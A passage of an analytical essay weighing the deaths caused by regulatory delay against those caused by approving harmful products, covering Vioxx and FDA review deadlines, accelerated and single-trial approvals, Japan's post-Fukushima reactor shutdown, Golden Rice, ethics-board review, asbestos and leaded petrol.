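David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues reached a far higher number in a 2005 study in *The Lancet*. They used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan, to compare Californians taking Vioxx with others taking similar painkillers. They then used the number of American prescriptions to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks and similar events. About 44% of such events are fatal, which implies 38,720 to 61,600 deaths, roughly 29 to 46 times as many as the database held.

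Counting these deaths turns PDUFA's estimated gain into a net loss. Deaths in the database took an average of 16.2 years of life each, and at that rate the total loss is between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years. That loss is valued at $32 billion to $232 billion, depending on the death toll, the value of a life-year and the discount rate. Subtracting it from the largest estimated gain, $31 billion, leaves a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion.

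That conclusion depends on a death toll that the FDA disputed. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, said "These are not real deaths" and called them the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. Every estimate of deaths from slow approval also comes from such a model, so anyone who accepts statistical deaths as evidence against delay should accept them here too.

The database was certainly missing many deaths. Reviews of similar reporting systems have found that about 94% of adverse events go unreported for some kinds of drug. If that were true of Vioxx, and if the drug had caused every reported death, the actual death toll would be about 22,500. This is well below Graham's range, but the life-years lost would still exceed the largest estimate of PDUFA's benefits.

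The figure of 16.2 years lost per death is weaker. It is based on average life expectancy for people of the same age and sex, but many of those who died probably already had heart disease. If each lost eight years instead, the total would be about 310,000 to 493,000 life-years.

The calculation also leaves out Vioxx's benefits. The drug relieved pain and was designed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. That could have saved lives, since the ulcers that misoprostol prevents can be fatal. Counting these benefits would reduce the loss, though probably not enough to cancel tens of thousands of deaths.

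The assumption that the FDA would never have approved Vioxx without PDUFA is a much bigger problem. Philipson and colleagues could safely assume this about their nine drugs because, with a life-year valued at $100,000, the gains still exceeded the losses. With Graham's death toll, whether the gains exceed the losses depends on this assumption.

A longer review probably would not have kept Vioxx off the market. Merck applied in November 1998, and the FDA approved the drug the following May. A longer review would have covered the same application, so it would have helped only if reviewers had noticed something they missed or demanded a larger trial. They could not have found a risk in data that a company withheld. European regulators also approved Vioxx, although they work to deadlines too.

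The table shows the break-even probability that a slower FDA would have kept Vioxx off the market permanently. Above that probability, the expected loss would outweigh the gain from PDUFA. The table excludes the other eight drugs.

| | If a life-year is worth $100,000 | If a life-year is worth $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from faster approvals | 140,000–310,000 life-years | 47,000–103,000 life-years |
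| Loss from Vioxx, using Graham's estimate | 627,000–998,000 life-years | 627,000–998,000 life-years |
| Chance of stopping Vioxx at which they balance | 14%–49% | 5%–16% |

A slower FDA might have approved Vioxx later. Suppose PDUFA brought the drug to market five months sooner, and Merck would have withdrawn it in September 2004 either way. Without PDUFA, Americans would then have taken it for 59 months instead of 64. If the harm was spread evenly over the 64 months, the extra five months account for 49,000 to 78,000 lost life-years. But if the danger would also have been discovered five months later, Americans would still have taken Vioxx for 64 months, and the delay would have saved nobody.

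Vioxx shows that the original estimate of 56,000 lost life-years was not an upper bound, but it does not show that PDUFA did more harm than good. If a life-year is worth $100,000, PDUFA's benefits probably exceeded its harms. At $300,000, the two are too close to say which was larger.

### Approvals just before the deadline

If deadlines made reviewers careless, drugs approved just before a deadline should cause the most harm. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that these drugs included the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol, all of which were later withdrawn.

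Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, reported with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a safety problem as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on an American drug label.

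The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Carpenter conceded that his team had missed "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, in which 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

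Those percentages are about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but with so few cases, reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result a lot. The two sides also disagreed about how common last-minute approvals were. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*), but in Carpenter's data only 28% were.

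There is also an innocent explanation. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, but a drug with worrying side effects will take them until the deadline. Such drugs would have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, said the agency would not approve a drug that wasn't ready, and could always refuse.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), tried to answer these objections by using more years of data and a wider range of safety problems, including safety alerts. They again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved in those periods had more safety problems. They suggested that deadline pressure mainly affects the last stage of a review, when the FDA and the company settle the label's warnings and the plans for managing risks, so reviewers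 may be right to approve a drug but get its warnings or risk plans wrong.

The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then reanalysed the data in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that Carpenter's team had left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the pattern) and that the data contained clear errors. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA had an interest in that result, but the criticism about confounding is sound, and Carpenter's earlier data had contained mistakes.

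The evidence for a deadline effect is therefore suggestive at best. Even if deadlines caused the whole gap in the corrected 2008 figures, they would account for about nine extra problem drugs in 13 years. Drugs with black box warnings usually stay on sale because they still help some patients. Carpenter and colleagues themselves note that deadlines could be worthwhile overall if they save enough time. If the harm is real, letting reviewers extend a deadline when serious questions remain might prevent much of it.

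### Approval before the final proof

PDUFA shortened the time the FDA took to read the evidence. Another reform of 1992, accelerated approval, let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before the evidence was complete. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that a company can win approval by showing an effect on a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement that should predict whether patients will benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients do benefit. For example, a cancer drug might win approval because it shrinks tumours, while researchers wait to see whether patients live longer.

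Patients can gain years of access to a drug that works, but if the surrogate endpoint proves misleading, they take a useless drug until it leaves the market. How long that takes depends on how quickly the company finishes the confirmatory trial and the FDA acts on a bad result. The company has less reason to finish the trial quickly once the drug is on sale.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long it can take to test and withdraw a drug after accelerated approval. The FDA granted that approval in February 2011. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found that Makena neither reduced premature births nor made babies healthier. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company contested the decision. The approval ended in April 2023, twelve years after it was granted and more than three years after the trial was published.

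Unlike Vioxx, Makena did harm mainly through wasted money, side effects and false hope. This kind of false approval is easy to overlook, as it was with the ineffective drugs sold before 1962. A count of safety withdrawals like the one Philipson and colleagues used would leave it out.

The problem can be addressed without abolishing accelerated approval. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the drug goes on sale. Starting the trial early shortens the period of uncertainty without making patients wait for the final result, and it makes recruiting patients for the trial easier.

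### One trial instead of two

The FDA's new default of one main trial plus supporting evidence applies to most new drugs, not only those for serious diseases. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) says the supporting evidence can include animal studies, research on how the drug works, results from similar drugs or data from ordinary medical care. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological medicines. According to the trade news site BioPharma Dive, they argued that modern methods would let the agency and companies concentrate on designing one good trial.

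Single-trial approvals were already common, especially for cancer drugs. One developer told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s.

In fields where the FDA had still expected two trials, however, the effect on errors could be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, 200 work, and each trial passes a working drug 90% of the time and a useless one 2.5% of the time. If a drug must pass two trials, 162 working drugs and almost no useless ones get through. If it must pass only one, 180 working drugs and about 20 useless ones get through. Dropping the second trial therefore gives patients 18 more working drugs but also about 20 useless ones, and all 180 working drugs can arrive sooner because nobody has to wait for a second trial.

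If only 40 of the 1,000 drugs work, dropping the second trial means approving about 4 more good drugs and 23 more useless ones, which is a much worse trade-off. The supporting evidence should screen out some of the useless drugs, but how many depends on its quality. Animal studies, for instance, are a weak substitute for a second trial if most drugs that work in animals fail in people.

Former FDA officials also objected to how the agency made the change, according to Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The agency's leaders announced it in a two-page journal article, without formal guidance or a new rule. Both men have since left the agency, according to *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from other policies that Makary had issued in journal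 articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. Those articles did not concern the one-trial default, which the FDA had already included in draft guidance in June. The guidance gives companies more to rely on than a journal article, but it is still a draft.

### Decisions in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher and promised recipients a decision within one or two months of a complete application, instead of the usual 10 to 12. It awarded the first nine vouchers that October, according to *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025), published by its parent agency, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

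A voucher did not lower the official standard of evidence. Companies could send in parts of an application as they finished them and had more contact with FDA staff. Reviewers made their own recommendation and discussed it with a council of senior officials, but the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page says the final decision stayed with the centre that normally handles the product.

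By November 2026 the FDA had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that several won approval at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. PDUFA saved less time on average, about five months, but the voucher figure applies to only a few drugs. Eglovitch (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that Makary's claims about the programme's speed had already drawn doubts by March. The FDA approved one of the 12, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, on a timetable typical of breakthrough cancer drugs, so its voucher may have made little difference.

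How much patients gained depends on which drugs went first. Eight months matters a great deal to someone with pancreatic cancer, but less to someone waiting for a higher dose of Wegovy, a weight-loss drug that was already on sale. A company could also qualify for faster review by moving production to the United States or making a drug more affordable. Those may be good aims, but they don't identify the drugs for which delay does the most harm.

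The consumer group CSPI (2026) told the FDA that these criteria politicised the choice of drugs and that such short reviews endangered consumers. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. PDUFA added staff as well as deadlines, but a voucher can speed up one drug by taking reviewers away from others, which makes patients wait longer for those drugs.

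McGovern cites a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved the programme. HHS denies this, but the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Career scientists are again setting the timetable for the remaining drugs.

It is too early to say whether the faster reviews let through more dangerous drugs. The FDA awarded the first vouchers in October 2025, so no drug approved with one has been on sale for much more than a year. Of the nine drugs that Philipson and colleagues counted as withdrawn under PDUFA, six left the market at least two calendar years after the year they were approved, and Vioxx left after five.

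## Do nuclear power, modified crops and research ethics review show the same pattern?

Researchers have also tried to count the deaths that caution causes outside drug approval. The best-known attempts concern Japan's nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident, a genetically modified rice that supplies vitamin A, and the ethics boards that review medical research. In all three cases, as during the wait for a COVID-19 vaccine, people used a substitute, and how much they lost depended on how good it was. Japan burned more coal and gas, people without the modified rice ate ordinary rice and took vitamin capsules, and patients received the usual hospital care.

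### Japan without its reactors

Japan had 54 reactors, 37 of them running, when a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. By May 2012 none were running. Two ran again for about a year, but otherwise Japan produced no nuclear power until August 2015. Power companies mostly burned imported fuel instead, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years.

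Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive. They compared Japan's ten regions, where prices generally rose most in those that had relied on reactors. A single company supplied households in each region and needed the government's permission to raise prices. It had to justify an increase by its costs, so changes in local demand are unlikely to explain the price rises.

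| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

The economists used monthly figures from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities. They found that when the price of electricity rose by 10%, households used about 3% less, usually a month or two later. They also found that an hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour at 15–19°C, so a full day raised it by about 0.67%.

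Finally, they tested whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. In simplified form, their equation is

log(death rate) = Σ αᵢTᵢ + δ log P + Σ λᵢ(Tᵢ × log P) + controls

Here Tᵢ is the number of recent hours in each temperature band, P is the price of electricity two months earlier, and λᵢ measures how much the price changes each band's effect. Below freezing, a 10% higher price added about 0.01 percentage points to the 0.028% effect of each hour, probably because people heated their homes less. Most homes in these cities use electric air conditioners for heating.

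Freezing weather killed about 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. The economists attribute 320 of those annual deaths to higher prices, or 1,280 over the four years. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths over that period.

They cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill 130 people, and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation. Together these make 1,362 deaths, slightly more than the 1,280 in the 21 cities. The claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the national estimate.

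That estimate is rough because the cold is concentrated in the north. Sapporo, the only Hokkaido city in the study, has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with about 43 in Tokyo. It has roughly 1.9 million of the sample's 36 million people but accounts for about three-fifths of the total exposure to freezing weather. Many homes there also burn kerosene or gas, so electricity prices may matter less. The effect of prices persisted when the economists left out the northern cities, but the remaining cities have far fewer freezing hours.

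The economists also attribute the whole price increase to the shutdown. But prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no reactors, and oil was expensive worldwide in those years. If prices would have risen by 14% everywhere anyway, the shutdown caused only about half to two-thirds of the increase in Hokkaido, Kansai and Tokyo. The national death toll would then be about 2,400 to 2,900, which is still higher than the accident's.

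The estimate is too low because it leaves out deaths from the air pollution that coal, gas and oil produce, and the effect of official campaigns urging people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns significantly increased deaths, mainly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of prices in hot weather, so the campaigns probably caused additional deaths.

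### How the Japanese study changed

Neidell and colleagues published the first version of their paper in October 2019 as *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. They concluded that ceasing nuclear production had "caused more harm than good" and contributed to more deaths than the Fukushima accident. In their December 2022 revision, they kept the death estimates and the claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident, but dropped the claim that the shutdown did more harm than good. They added that a meltdown can be catastrophic, that Fukushima's low radiation toll doesn't guarantee a low toll in the next accident, and that the evacuation displaced many people and left land that is expensive to clean up. They concluded that the deaths from closing existing plants should count in the decision.

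The revised conclusion is better supported. Closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused, not with the deaths from the Fukushima accident.

If only deaths count, the shutdown still looks worse than running the reactors. Between 2,400 and 4,500 deaths over four years is about 600 to 1,100 a year. The reactors would have to cause an accident as deadly as Fukushima every one to two years to kill as many people. Japan's first commercial reactor started in 1966, 45 years before Fukushima. If serious accidents happen once every 45 years, each would have to kill roughly 27,000 to 50,000 people to match the shutdown. An accident that bad is hard to rule out, but the argument for closing every reactor depends heavily on that possibility, or on the value of avoiding mass evacuation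 and contaminated land.

A slower restart may also have improved safety somewhat by giving inspectors time to check whether other plants were exposed to the same danger as Fukushima. The study estimates the harm from having almost no nuclear power for several years, so it is little help in judging whether a short closure for inspection would have been worthwhile.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack the vitamin can go blind and are more likely to die from infections such as measles. The scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer developed a prototype in 1999, and supporters expected farmers to be growing it by 2002. By 2013, no country had approved it for cultivation.

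In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated how much India had lost through a ten-year delay to Golden Rice. They started from a calculation by Alexander Stein and colleagues that India lost 2.3 million disability-adjusted life-years annually to vitamin A deficiency. This measure adds the years people lose by dying early to a share of the years they live with illness or disability. Wesseler and Zilberman used Stein's pessimistic scenario, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these years annually, or 9% of the total.

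The loss over a decade comes to 2.04 million years of healthy life. Wesseler and Zilberman put it at 1.4 million after discounting at 3% a year. They call these "life years lost", but the total includes years lived with blindness and other illness as well as years lost to early death.

They then asked how large a cost the Indian government must have feared to justify waiting. Valuing each year of healthy life at a deliberately low $500, they calculated that Golden Rice was worth $2.76 billion to India after subtracting the costs of promoting it and maintaining the seed. They assumed that the government feared some further cost, such as environmental harm or a political backlash, and had an even chance of learning after about ten years that the fear was unfounded. Being able to approve the rice then made waiting worth about $1.07 billion.

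Waiting was therefore the better choice only if the feared cost exceeded about $1.7 billion ($2.76 billion minus $1.07 billion). Spread over ten years, that is $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this as a minimum measure of the opposition's "economic power".

The reasoning assumes that the government knew the benefits, had a finished product to approve, and refused because of opposition. If any of these is wrong, we can't infer anything about opponents from the $1.7 billion. The assumption that there was a finished product is the weakest. The first Golden Rice contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, while later versions contained up to 35. As late as 2014, the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the crop, reported that its leading version had yielded less than comparable local varieties in trials. Regulators can't have caused the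 whole decade's delay in India if breeders had no suitable seed for much of it.

Rules on genetically modified crops probably also slowed the breeders by making field trials more difficult and expensive, but Wesseler and Zilberman do not separate this part of the technical delay from the time breeders would have needed anyway. Under their assumptions, 1.4 million years is a reasonable estimate of what India would have gained from having a working product ten years sooner, but it overstates the loss that regulators and campaigners caused.

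### A permit and a court order in the Philippines

The Philippines is a clearer example because its regulators did approve the crop. In July 2021 they issued the world's first permit to grow Golden Rice commercially. The permit went to the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body that had bred a local version called Malusog Rice. Farmers in selected provinces began planting it in 2022.

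That October the farmer-scientist network MASIPAG and other opponents petitioned the Supreme Court for a *writ of kalikasan*, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permit on 17 April 2024. The appeals court also stopped work on an eggplant engineered to resist insects, until the developers had settled all the safety, health and legal issues, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

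Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects on the environment. This reasoning is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle. A developer could not satisfy it by running more trials, because no trial can provide full certainty.

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court in October 2024. The appeal was still pending in April 2026, according to *Opening pathways to transformative change* (2026), an Australian National University article about a scientist who worked on the project. The Philippines has continued to allow other modified crops. Filipino farmers grow 741,000 hectares of modified maize. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports that regulators approved a modified rice high in iron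 and zinc in April 2026.

The court's order probably led to few deaths in its first year, because the programme was still small. In 2023 farmers grew the rice on 117 of the country's 4.8 million hectares of rice land. PhilRice hoped for the rice to make up 10% of national production within five to eight years, so most of the deaths will come later, if the delay continues and the rice works as intended.

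The potential benefit is large. PhilRice's *Malusog Rice Q&As* (2025) reports that 15.5% of Filipino children under five, about two million, lacked vitamin A in 2018–19. It calculates from the rice's nutrient content and people's diets that a cup of the cooked rice would supply 30–50% of a young child's average requirement. But no independent study has yet tested whether eating the rice improves people's vitamin A levels, and the order makes such a study harder to carry out.

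### What opponents say about yields and alternatives

MASIPAG argues that the court saved farmers from a poor crop. Its report, which the campaign site GMWatch published as *The Philippines dodged a hidden bullet with its ruling against Golden Rice* (2024), describes a farmer who harvested 1,500 kilograms of Golden Rice from half a hectare. His usual variety gave him 3,000 kilograms in dry seasons and up to 5,000 in good ones. He also saw a viral disease and suspected that the new seed had brought it.

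According to the report, Golden Rice yielded an average of 2.8 tonnes per hectare in 2023, compared with 4.3 for Philippine rice generally. If farmers planted 500,000 hectares of it, the Philippines would lose 750,000 tonnes of rice a year, or about 4% of its harvest. Poor families might then pay more for food, which could worsen malnutrition.

MASIPAG doesn't give enough support for these figures. The report says that 47 hectares produced 1,360 kilograms, which would be about 29 kilograms per hectare, far below 2.8 tonnes. It also subtracts 750,000 tonnes from 20.64 million and gets 18.28 million, when the answer is 19.89 million. One farmer's bad harvest can't show whether the added genes caused it, since weather, soil and disease also affect yields.

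PhilRice reports average yields of 3.2 to 4.9 tonnes per hectare and calls them comparable with existing varieties of the same type. But it also gives a combined harvest of 143 tonnes alongside the 117 hectares, which is puzzling because that would be only 1.2 tonnes per hectare if both numbers covered the same fields and seasons. The fairest test would be to grow Golden Rice next to the same variety without the added genes. PhilRice says its trials found no unintended effect on yield, which is better evidence than a comparison of farms, although it comes from the crop's developer.

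The opponents' argument about alternatives is stronger. Vitamin capsules, fortified food, breastfeeding and vegetables can prevent deficiency, and MASIPAG credits government programmes with reducing it from a severe public health problem to a moderate one. PhilRice agrees that these measures have helped and presents its rice as an addition to them. The rice would therefore do the most good for the children other programmes miss, who are only some of those at risk.

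These alternatives do not justify a ban by themselves. A family can eat Golden Rice and also take capsules, and existing programmes have not supplied enough vitamin A to children who are still deficient. Wesseler and Zilberman cite estimates that the rice would save a year of healthy life in India for about $3 to $19, much less than other methods. If the rice costs the same and yields as much as ordinary rice, even a modest improvement in nutrition could be worthwhile. If it yields much less, farmers have good reason not to plant it, and they can make that choice without a court order.

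### Ethics boards and the price of a slower trial

A research ethics board decides whether researchers may carry out a study on people, and can demand changes to the design or the consent form. If a board delays a useful trial, the delay mostly harms future patients, who receive worse treatment until doctors see the result.

Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to estimate this loss in *A Method to Estimate the Cost in Lives of Ethics Board Review of Biomedical Research* (2011). In simplified form,

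lives lost = years of delay × patients treated each year × deaths prevented per patient treated

ISIS-2, a heart-attack trial published in 1988, shows how the method works. Its organisers enrolled 17,187 patients in 16 countries and gave them aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. Within five weeks, 13.2% of patients given neither drug had died of heart disease or related causes, compared with 8.0% of those given both. The combination therefore prevented about 52 deaths for every 1,000 patients treated.

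Doctors in Britain could use their own judgment about how much to tell a patient in the middle of a heart attack. American boards usually required a long written consent form, and the trial's organisers later complained that this had made recruitment slow. Suppose the American rules delayed the result by six months. CEI's figure for streptokinase was 700,000 American heart-attack patients a year. If a quarter of them would have received both drugs once the result was known, the loss is

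0.5 years × (700,000 × 0.25) patients a year × 0.052 ≈ 4,550 lives

If every patient had received both drugs, the total would be 18,200. The total is also proportional to the delay, which is the hardest number to establish because nobody ran ISIS-2 with shorter forms for comparison. Hospitals in other countries could also have made up for slow American recruitment, which would have shortened the delay.

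The calculation also assumes that doctors were waiting for ISIS-2. To some extent they were, since British surveys found that routine use of both drugs rose sharply around the time it appeared. But an Italian trial of nearly 12,000 patients had already shown in 1986 that streptokinase reduced deaths. Doctors persuaded by that result did not need ISIS-2 to start using the drug, so only part of the 52 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients depended on the later trial.

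Estimates for different regulators could also count the same deaths twice. CEI had already blamed the FDA's two-year review of streptokinase for 22,000 deaths, and an estimate for the ethics boards would include some of the same patients. If two regulators hold up the same treatment at the same time, removing either delay may save nobody until the other ends.

ISIS-2 was also an unusually valuable trial, and most studies that boards review will not save thousands of lives. But a trial can also be useful by finding that a treatment does harm. In 1989 an American trial found that two drugs doctors prescribed to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were killing patients. Delaying that trial by six months would have meant six more months of harmful prescriptions. This makes the case against slow ethics review stronger in one respect than the case against slow drug approval, because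 research can save lives whether or not the treatment works.

Defenders of ethics boards point to the abuses that led to them. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 without treating them. It deceived the men about the study and withheld penicillin even after the drug had become the standard cure. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that made review boards a condition of federal funding for research on people.

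An estimate of lives lost to delay leaves out people's right to refuse to take part and any trials that never happen because people have stopped trusting researchers. It is harder to say whether boards prevent much harm today. A board approved the Johns Hopkins University asthma study in which Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in 2001 after inhaling a chemical. But boards' successes are mostly invisible, because an abusive study that never takes place has no victims to count. The evidence from ISIS-2 supports shorter forms and quicker decisions for low-risk trials of this kind, but not doing without review.

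### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The record of hazards that governments restricted too late is at least as serious. British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898. By 1960 researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears decades after exposure. Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

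*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, cites a Dutch estimate of the harm from such a delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have avoided about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and €19 billion in costs. That is around 1,200 victims for each year of delay, in a country that then had fewer than 16 million people.

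This estimate has the same weakness as Gieringer's and CEI's, since it depends on an imagined earlier decision whose date was chosen with hindsight. The asbestos evidence is stronger in one way, because doctors can identify many of the victims by their mesothelioma, which has few other causes.

Almost all the victims of leaded petrol are anonymous. American companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. Five workers died at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and public health experts warned the following year that lead in exhaust might slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for further study, which was left largely to the industry. The United States began to phase out lead only in the 1970s and banned it in fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

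Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or nearly three points each. No parent could tell that lead had made a particular child slightly less able. These losses are as hard to see as those in the invisible graveyard, but they came from allowing a product to be sold.

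### Counting false alarms

If governments often restricted harmless things, there should be many examples. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature for them and reported the results in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second *Late Lessons* report (2013), which built on a study they had published with a colleague in 2007. They found 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm in health or environmental regulation, but after examining the evidence they accepted only four as false alarms.

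The four were saccharin, food irradiation, a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, and the feared return of a disease that had damaged the American maize crop. In the other 84, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, nobody had regulated the product, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or the critics were really objecting to a trade-off between two risks.

This is good evidence that critics of precaution have often chosen bad examples. If scientists later confirm that a product was dangerous, the regulator who restricted it was right. But Hansen and Tickner started from a list of accusations, so four out of 88 is the share of accusations that held up, not the share of all restrictions that were mistaken. The list could not include false rejections that nobody would accuse a regulator of causing, such as a product that a company abandoned before applying or one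 whose benefits nobody ever discovered.

Their definition also excludes most of the losses that critics of drug regulation complain about. Beta-blockers had real side effects, so a delay in approving them would not count as a false alarm even if thousands of people died as a result. The Japanese shutdown would not count either, because reactors are dangerous and the complaint is about the danger of what replaced them. The definition also leaves out cases that remain uncertain, although a mistaken restriction can prevent the research that would resolve them.

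Even the four accepted cases differ from a typical false rejection. American regulators proposed banning saccharin in 1977, but Congress blocked the ban and saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label. In the swine flu case, the precaution was to vaccinate more than 40 million Americans quickly against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine appears to have caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder, so the harm came from acting too fast.

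The agency's own cases have the opposite bias. Its editors chose asbestos, leaded petrol and similar examples because early warnings about them had proved correct. Measuring how often each error happens would require following up every restriction and every permission from a given period. The FDA's review of the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did this for one kind of permission, but no comparable review covers products that regulators refused.

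### Why caution costs more in some cases

Refusing a product does little harm if people have a good substitute. Oil companies knew in the 1920s that alcohol could also stop engines knocking, so banning lead in petrol would have made driving somewhat more expensive and less convenient. Before the ISIS-2 trial, a patient with a heart attack had nothing nearly as good as streptokinase and aspirin together. Japan replaced nuclear power with fuel that cost more and polluted the air. A reviewer can often judge the substitute before making a decision, because it is already in use.

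It also matters whether stopping later would end the harm. A country can close faulty reactors, and farmers who dislike a new rice can plant another variety next season, although some modified seed may remain mixed with ordinary rice. Asbestos kills people decades after they breathe it, so a ban cannot save those already exposed. This gives reviewers a reason to be stricter when a product's harms would appear late or spread widely before anyone noticed. Rejection can also do permanent harm. Wesseler and Zilberman classed 74% of the health benefits of Golden Rice as irreversible, mainly because the rice would prevent death and blindness in children.

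Finally, the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit. A meltdown would do the most harm to people near the reactor, while the higher electricity prices after a shutdown most hurt poorer households across the country. Trial volunteers take risks to help future patients, which is a reason to ask for their consent even when the resulting delay leads to deaths. Fuel companies profited from leaded petrol, while children who had no say breathed the exhaust.

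## Why might reviewers reject too much, and when do they approve too much?

Reviewers seldom take the drug or live near the reactor they are judging, so blame is usually the only way their mistakes affect them. Critics of the FDA argue that the agency is too cautious because approving a bad drug draws far more blame than rejecting a good one.

### How blame raises the threshold

When an approved drug kills people, Congress can summon the official who approved it and demand an explanation. When an official rejects a drug that would have worked, the victims are anonymous and their families blame the disease. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* points out that reviewers are immune from negligence lawsuits, but a hearing or a newspaper story can still damage a career. An official who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore demand more evidence than one who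 mainly wants to prevent deaths.

Let p be the probability that a drug is good, B the deaths that would follow from rejecting it if it is good, and H the deaths that would follow from approving it if it is bad. A reviewer who wants to minimise deaths approves when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when

p > H / (B + H)

Now suppose each death from a false approval brings k times as much blame as a death from a false rejection. A reviewer who wants to minimise blame approves when

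p > kH / (B + kH)

If B and H are equal, the first reviewer approves any drug that is more likely good than bad. The second approves a drug only if the probability that it is good is at least 67% when k is 2, or 91% when k is 10.

Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and later became one of its critics, saw this happen. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying that if anything went wrong, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." The motive was clear, but the delay was short. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the company applied.

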